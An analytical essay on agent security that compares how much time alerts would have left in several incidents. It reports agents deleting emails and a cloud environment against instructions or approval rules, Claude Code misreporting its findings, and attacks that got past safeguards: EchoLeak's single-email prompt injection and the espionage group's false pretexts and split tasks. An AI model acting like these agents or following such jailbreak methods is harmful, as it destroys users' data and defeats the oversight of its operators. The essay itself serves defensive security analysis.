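The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stayed for 58 hours, which left plenty of time to stop them. People who put prevention first expect most harm from AI agents to happen much faster. They argue that an agent acts every few seconds, or several times a second, while a person needs minutes at best to read an alert and respond. The agent already has valid credentials and access to data, so it can do harm without breaking in or exploring, and the harmful action looks like its ordinary work. If the harm can't be undone, the alert often only records the loss, so they think a company would do better to remove the dangerous permission.

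The last step depends on the kind of harm. Harm is irreversible if the company cannot undo it later, as with a leak of home addresses or the deletion of files that have no backup. Harm grows with time if containment would prevent some of it, as when an intruder spreads through a network or keeps copying data. Many incidents involve both. In a continuing theft, the company cannot undo the loss of records already taken, but a response can still protect the rest. The value of an alert depends on how much harm is still to come when someone can act on it.

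### Harm from an agent that already had access

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the personal agent OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Yue saw this happening but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer the agent was on.

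A faster alert would not have saved anything here because dwell time was close to zero. All of the delay was in the response, and a stop command that worked from a phone would have shortened it.

Yue's instruction was a preventive control, but it existed only in the text the model was working from. According to her explanation in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the large inbox made the session so long that the software compressed its earlier contents, and the agent lost the instruction. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. It's less clear how much email Yue permanently lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the agent as having "attempted" to delete emails, and many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks.

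By one account, an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 also began with a deletion. People familiar with the matter, quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon's AI coding assistant Kiro caused 13-hour AWS outage in China*, said the company's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. One system was down for 13 hours. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and denies that AI was the cause. It says the disruption affected one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions.

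People usually notice an outage quickly, and rebuilding probably took up most of the 13 hours, so a faster alert might not have saved much time. The two accounts differ on blame, but both cite permissions. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions and could proceed without that approval. Amazon now lists mandatory peer review for access to production systems among its safeguards.

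EchoLeak is the closest real example to the single email in the support-agent attack. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract private data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. The attack got past a Microsoft classifier for injected instructions and a measure that removes links. Copilot could leak the data in a single exchange, so an alert might have protected only users targeted after the first.

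Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft says no attacker obtained user data through the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows that an instant leak is possible, but not how often such leaks happen. Because the controls that failed were preventive, it also shows that putting prevention first requires more than guardrails.

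### A database theft with an hour's pause

On May 10, 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which the attacker used an AI agent. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker broke into a notebook server, which lets people run code through a web browser, and took two cloud credentials from it. The attacker used these to fetch a login key for a second server, from which the agent copied an internal database. Clark, who works at Sysdig, says this took under an hour, but the timestamps add up to almost 69 minutes.

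| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook server |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen cloud credential |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the login key |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the second server |
| 19:32:01 | First attempt to copy a database table |
| 19:32:23 | Request for six tables at once |

The work on the second server took 113 seconds, and it's hard to see how a person could have intervened in that time. But the attacker had waited about an hour between finding the cloud credentials and using them. The staff in Schwartau's example need a little over nine minutes to respond. They would have finished with 58 minutes to spare if an alert had fired when the search for credentials began, but more than three minutes late if it had fired at the first use of a stolen credential.

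Automatic revocation might not have helped at that point either. The attacker asked for the login key 21 seconds after first using the cloud credential, and the key would have kept working after the company revoked the credential, so a response would have had to cover both the key and the credential.

The attacker also spread 12 requests for the key over 11 network addresses in 22 seconds. A rule that counts requests per address would have missed the burst, but counting requests per secret could have caught it.

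Clark infers that an agent was at work because the commands were formatted for a program to read. One included a stray comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." The evidence is circumstantial but fairly convincing, given the attack's pace. Clark doesn't say whose database it was, whether it was a decoy, or whether anyone tried to stop the attack, so the case shows how much time defenders could have had but not how they would have used it.

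### Four days of preparation for a three-minute export

Drift is a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant investigated the intrusion and dated its start to March 22, 2025. The attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then into Drift's cloud systems, and stole the tokens that Drift used to reach its customers' data. From August 8 to 18, the attacker used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, 151 days after the intrusion began.

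The attacker used a chatbot's valid credentials without injecting a prompt. The attack is still a fair test of the claim that such misuse happens too fast and looks too ordinary to catch.

Cloudflare (2025), one of hundreds of victims, published a timeline exact to the second. The attacker first logged in at 22:14 on August 12 and ran a broad query on support cases the following evening. On August 14 the attacker spent hours counting records, studying how the support team worked and checking how many requests the system allowed. The bulk export on August 17 took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare learned about it on August 23 from Salesforce and Salesloft.

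An alert on the export would have done little more than record the loss, which is consistent with the prevention-first argument. An alert on the first login would have left 21 hours to prevent the first theft of case data and 109 hours to prevent the export. This alert would also have been fairly easy to build, because Drift connected from a known list of addresses. Salesloft later advised customers to treat connections from any other address as suspect. The same list could have blocked the attacker outright, and Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

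The theft from Cloudflare took minutes, but the whole campaign lasted ten days. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it began as early as August 8. An alert that comes too late for one company can still protect another. If an early victim had noticed the theft and warned Salesloft on August 8, Cloudflare might have lost nothing.

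The stolen text also included 104 tokens that Cloudflare had issued to its customers. Cloudflare can't undo the leak of customers' contact details, but the tokens were dangerous only until it replaced them, more than a week after the theft. It found no suspicious use of them.

The attacker tried to hide the export by deleting the job that ran it, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the attack from other logs. Working out its full extent took longer. Salesloft first indicated that the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email product to read a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens in response, about eight days after the main containment.

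### An attack that the model's provider noticed

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack other organizations. The group targeted about 30 and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. It banned the group's accounts over ten days as it found them, and notified affected organizations. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so we can't calculate the dwell time.

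The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, which got them past the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so sustained. A provider can see the same customer attacking many targets, while a target can usually see only the attack on itself.

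The operation made several requests a second at its peak, but the attacks still took hours. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. It also overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so the operators had to check its results. A target that responded to alerts within an hour would have had a reasonable chance of interrupting either stage.

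Banning an account only partly contains an intrusion. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove a backdoor from a victim's network. The group could also have switched to a model running on its own machines, which no provider would monitor. Anthropic's detection probably spared some targets, but the report includes no estimate of how many.

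### Intrusions that outlast the logs

At the other extreme, intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives them lasting remote access, went undetected for 393 days on average, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes the intrusions, which didn't depend on AI agents, to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders install the backdoor on network appliances, such as remote-access devices, that can't run ordinary endpoint monitoring. Security teams often leave these devices out of their central logs and sometimes don't know they exist.

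CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) reports that intruders were on one victim's web server by April 11, 2024, and copied a database of account credentials the same day. They still had access on September 3, 2025, 510 days later. Responding two days after the theft would not have kept the credentials secret, but the organization could have changed them and prevented well over a year of further access. Yoder and colleagues found that these intruders often wanted the email of particular people. Because new messages arrive every day, even a very late alert would have limited the damage.

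A long intrusion also outlasts the evidence of how it began. If a company keeps logs for 90 days, which Kutscher describes as standard, and discovers an intruder after 393 days, it has no logs from the first 303 days. In many of the cases that Yoder and colleagues describe, no trace of the original break-in remained. A company that doesn't know how an intruder got in or which accounts they used can't be sure it has closed the security hole and reset the right accounts.

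The intruders made detection harder by removing BRICKSTORM from some systems, where investigators found evidence of it only in old backup images. At one organization, they installed a new copy after the investigation had started and set it not to contact its control server until a date months away, so checking network traffic before then would not have revealed it.

Yoder and colleagues suggest a simple way to catch the program once it makes contact. An appliance rarely has a reason to connect to anyone but its manufacturer, so other outgoing traffic from its management address is very suspicious. An egress rule could block that traffic if the company knows the device is there.

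Patching couldn't have prevented every case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Volexity found BRICKSTORM on a victim's file-storage system in September 2025. The intruders had exploited a flaw that the manufacturer didn't fix until March 2026. They also reached the system from addresses belonging to the victim's own remote-access service, which would have made the connections look internal.

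Log retention would matter in the same way for the support agent with a malicious entry in its memory. If the entry is six months old and the company deletes its tool-call logs after 90 days, nobody can tell which customers' records the attacker received in the first three months. The company would have to warn every customer or guess which ones were affected. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending those from network devices to central storage.

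### How much time an alert would have left

The timelines allow a rough comparison. "Main loss" means the largest single loss in each case. The times assume an immediate response to the alert.

| Case | Earliest useful alert | Time left before the main loss | What a later response could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | First deletion without approval | Almost none | Deletion of the remaining emails |
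| Amazon outage | Deletion of the environment | None | Part of the downtime |
| EchoLeak | Copilot's answer | None | Leaks from other users |
| Sysdig's database theft | Search for credentials | 68 minutes | Use of any credentials in the database |
| Cloudflare's Salesforce data | First login | 109 hours | Use of the 104 tokens |
| AI-run espionage | First login to a database | Up to 6 hours | Attacks on other targets |
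| BRICKSTORM victim | Arrival on the web server | Possibly less than a day | More than a year of access |

The prevention-first argument fits the inbox, the outage and EchoLeak, where the agent already had permission to read or delete what it leaked or destroyed. In the other cases, an attacker had to get in and look around, which usually took between an hour and several days, even with an AI agent doing much of the work. The July 2026 intrusion fits this second pattern, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from outside. I think the argument about speed is right about a company's own agent but mostly wrong about outside attackers who use agents.

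The attackers in the Drift and Sysdig cases used valid credentials from unfamiliar addresses, so the credentials made less difference to detection than the argument assumes. When an injected instruction takes over a company's own agent, there is no unfamiliar address to detect.

Seven cases are too few to show how common each kind is. Of the three fast incidents, two were mistakes and one was a demonstration by researchers, so none involved a criminal stealing data through someone else's agent in a single exchange. Such thefts may be rare, or they may go unnoticed.

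### Making room for a response

A company can sometimes change its systems so that sudden harm becomes gradual or reversible. An email service can keep deleted messages for 30 days so that their owner can recover them. If the support agent's company held unusual outgoing messages for ten minutes, and each hold triggered an alert, it would have that long to stop the single-email attack.

Rate limits depend on detection in the same way. The export at Cloudflare took 202 seconds. A limit that made it a thousand times slower would have extended it to 56 hours, until the evening of August 19, and the attacker would still have finished before Salesloft revoked the tokens. If an alert had fired at the start of the export, the same limit could have saved nearly all the data. Removing the permission to export every support case would have been simpler, since a sales chatbot probably has little need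 for it.

Credentials that expire can limit the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its connected services every week. If it had done so before the attack, there would have been about a 65% chance of a replacement in the 109 hours between the first login and the export. A replacement would have stopped the export only if the attacker couldn't steal the new token too, and someone already inside Drift's systems probably could have.

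Approvals work best for rare, consequential actions. The operators in the espionage campaign wanted speed but still spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing each database extraction that had taken Claude several hours. A company could require similar reviews before an agent deletes an environment or exports a table, though checking every reply from a support agent would be much harder. The system must also prevent the agent from losing the approval rule, as Yue's agent did, or bypassing it, as Kiro reportedly did.

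With backups, a deletion lasts only until someone restores the data. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too, and an agent with its operator's full permissions may be able to. Kutscher says ransomware groups already delete backups from cloud storage, and recommends keeping copies that nobody can alter, separate from the company's usual account system.

A backup does nothing about a leak, so for personal data any delay or approval has to come before the agent sends the message.
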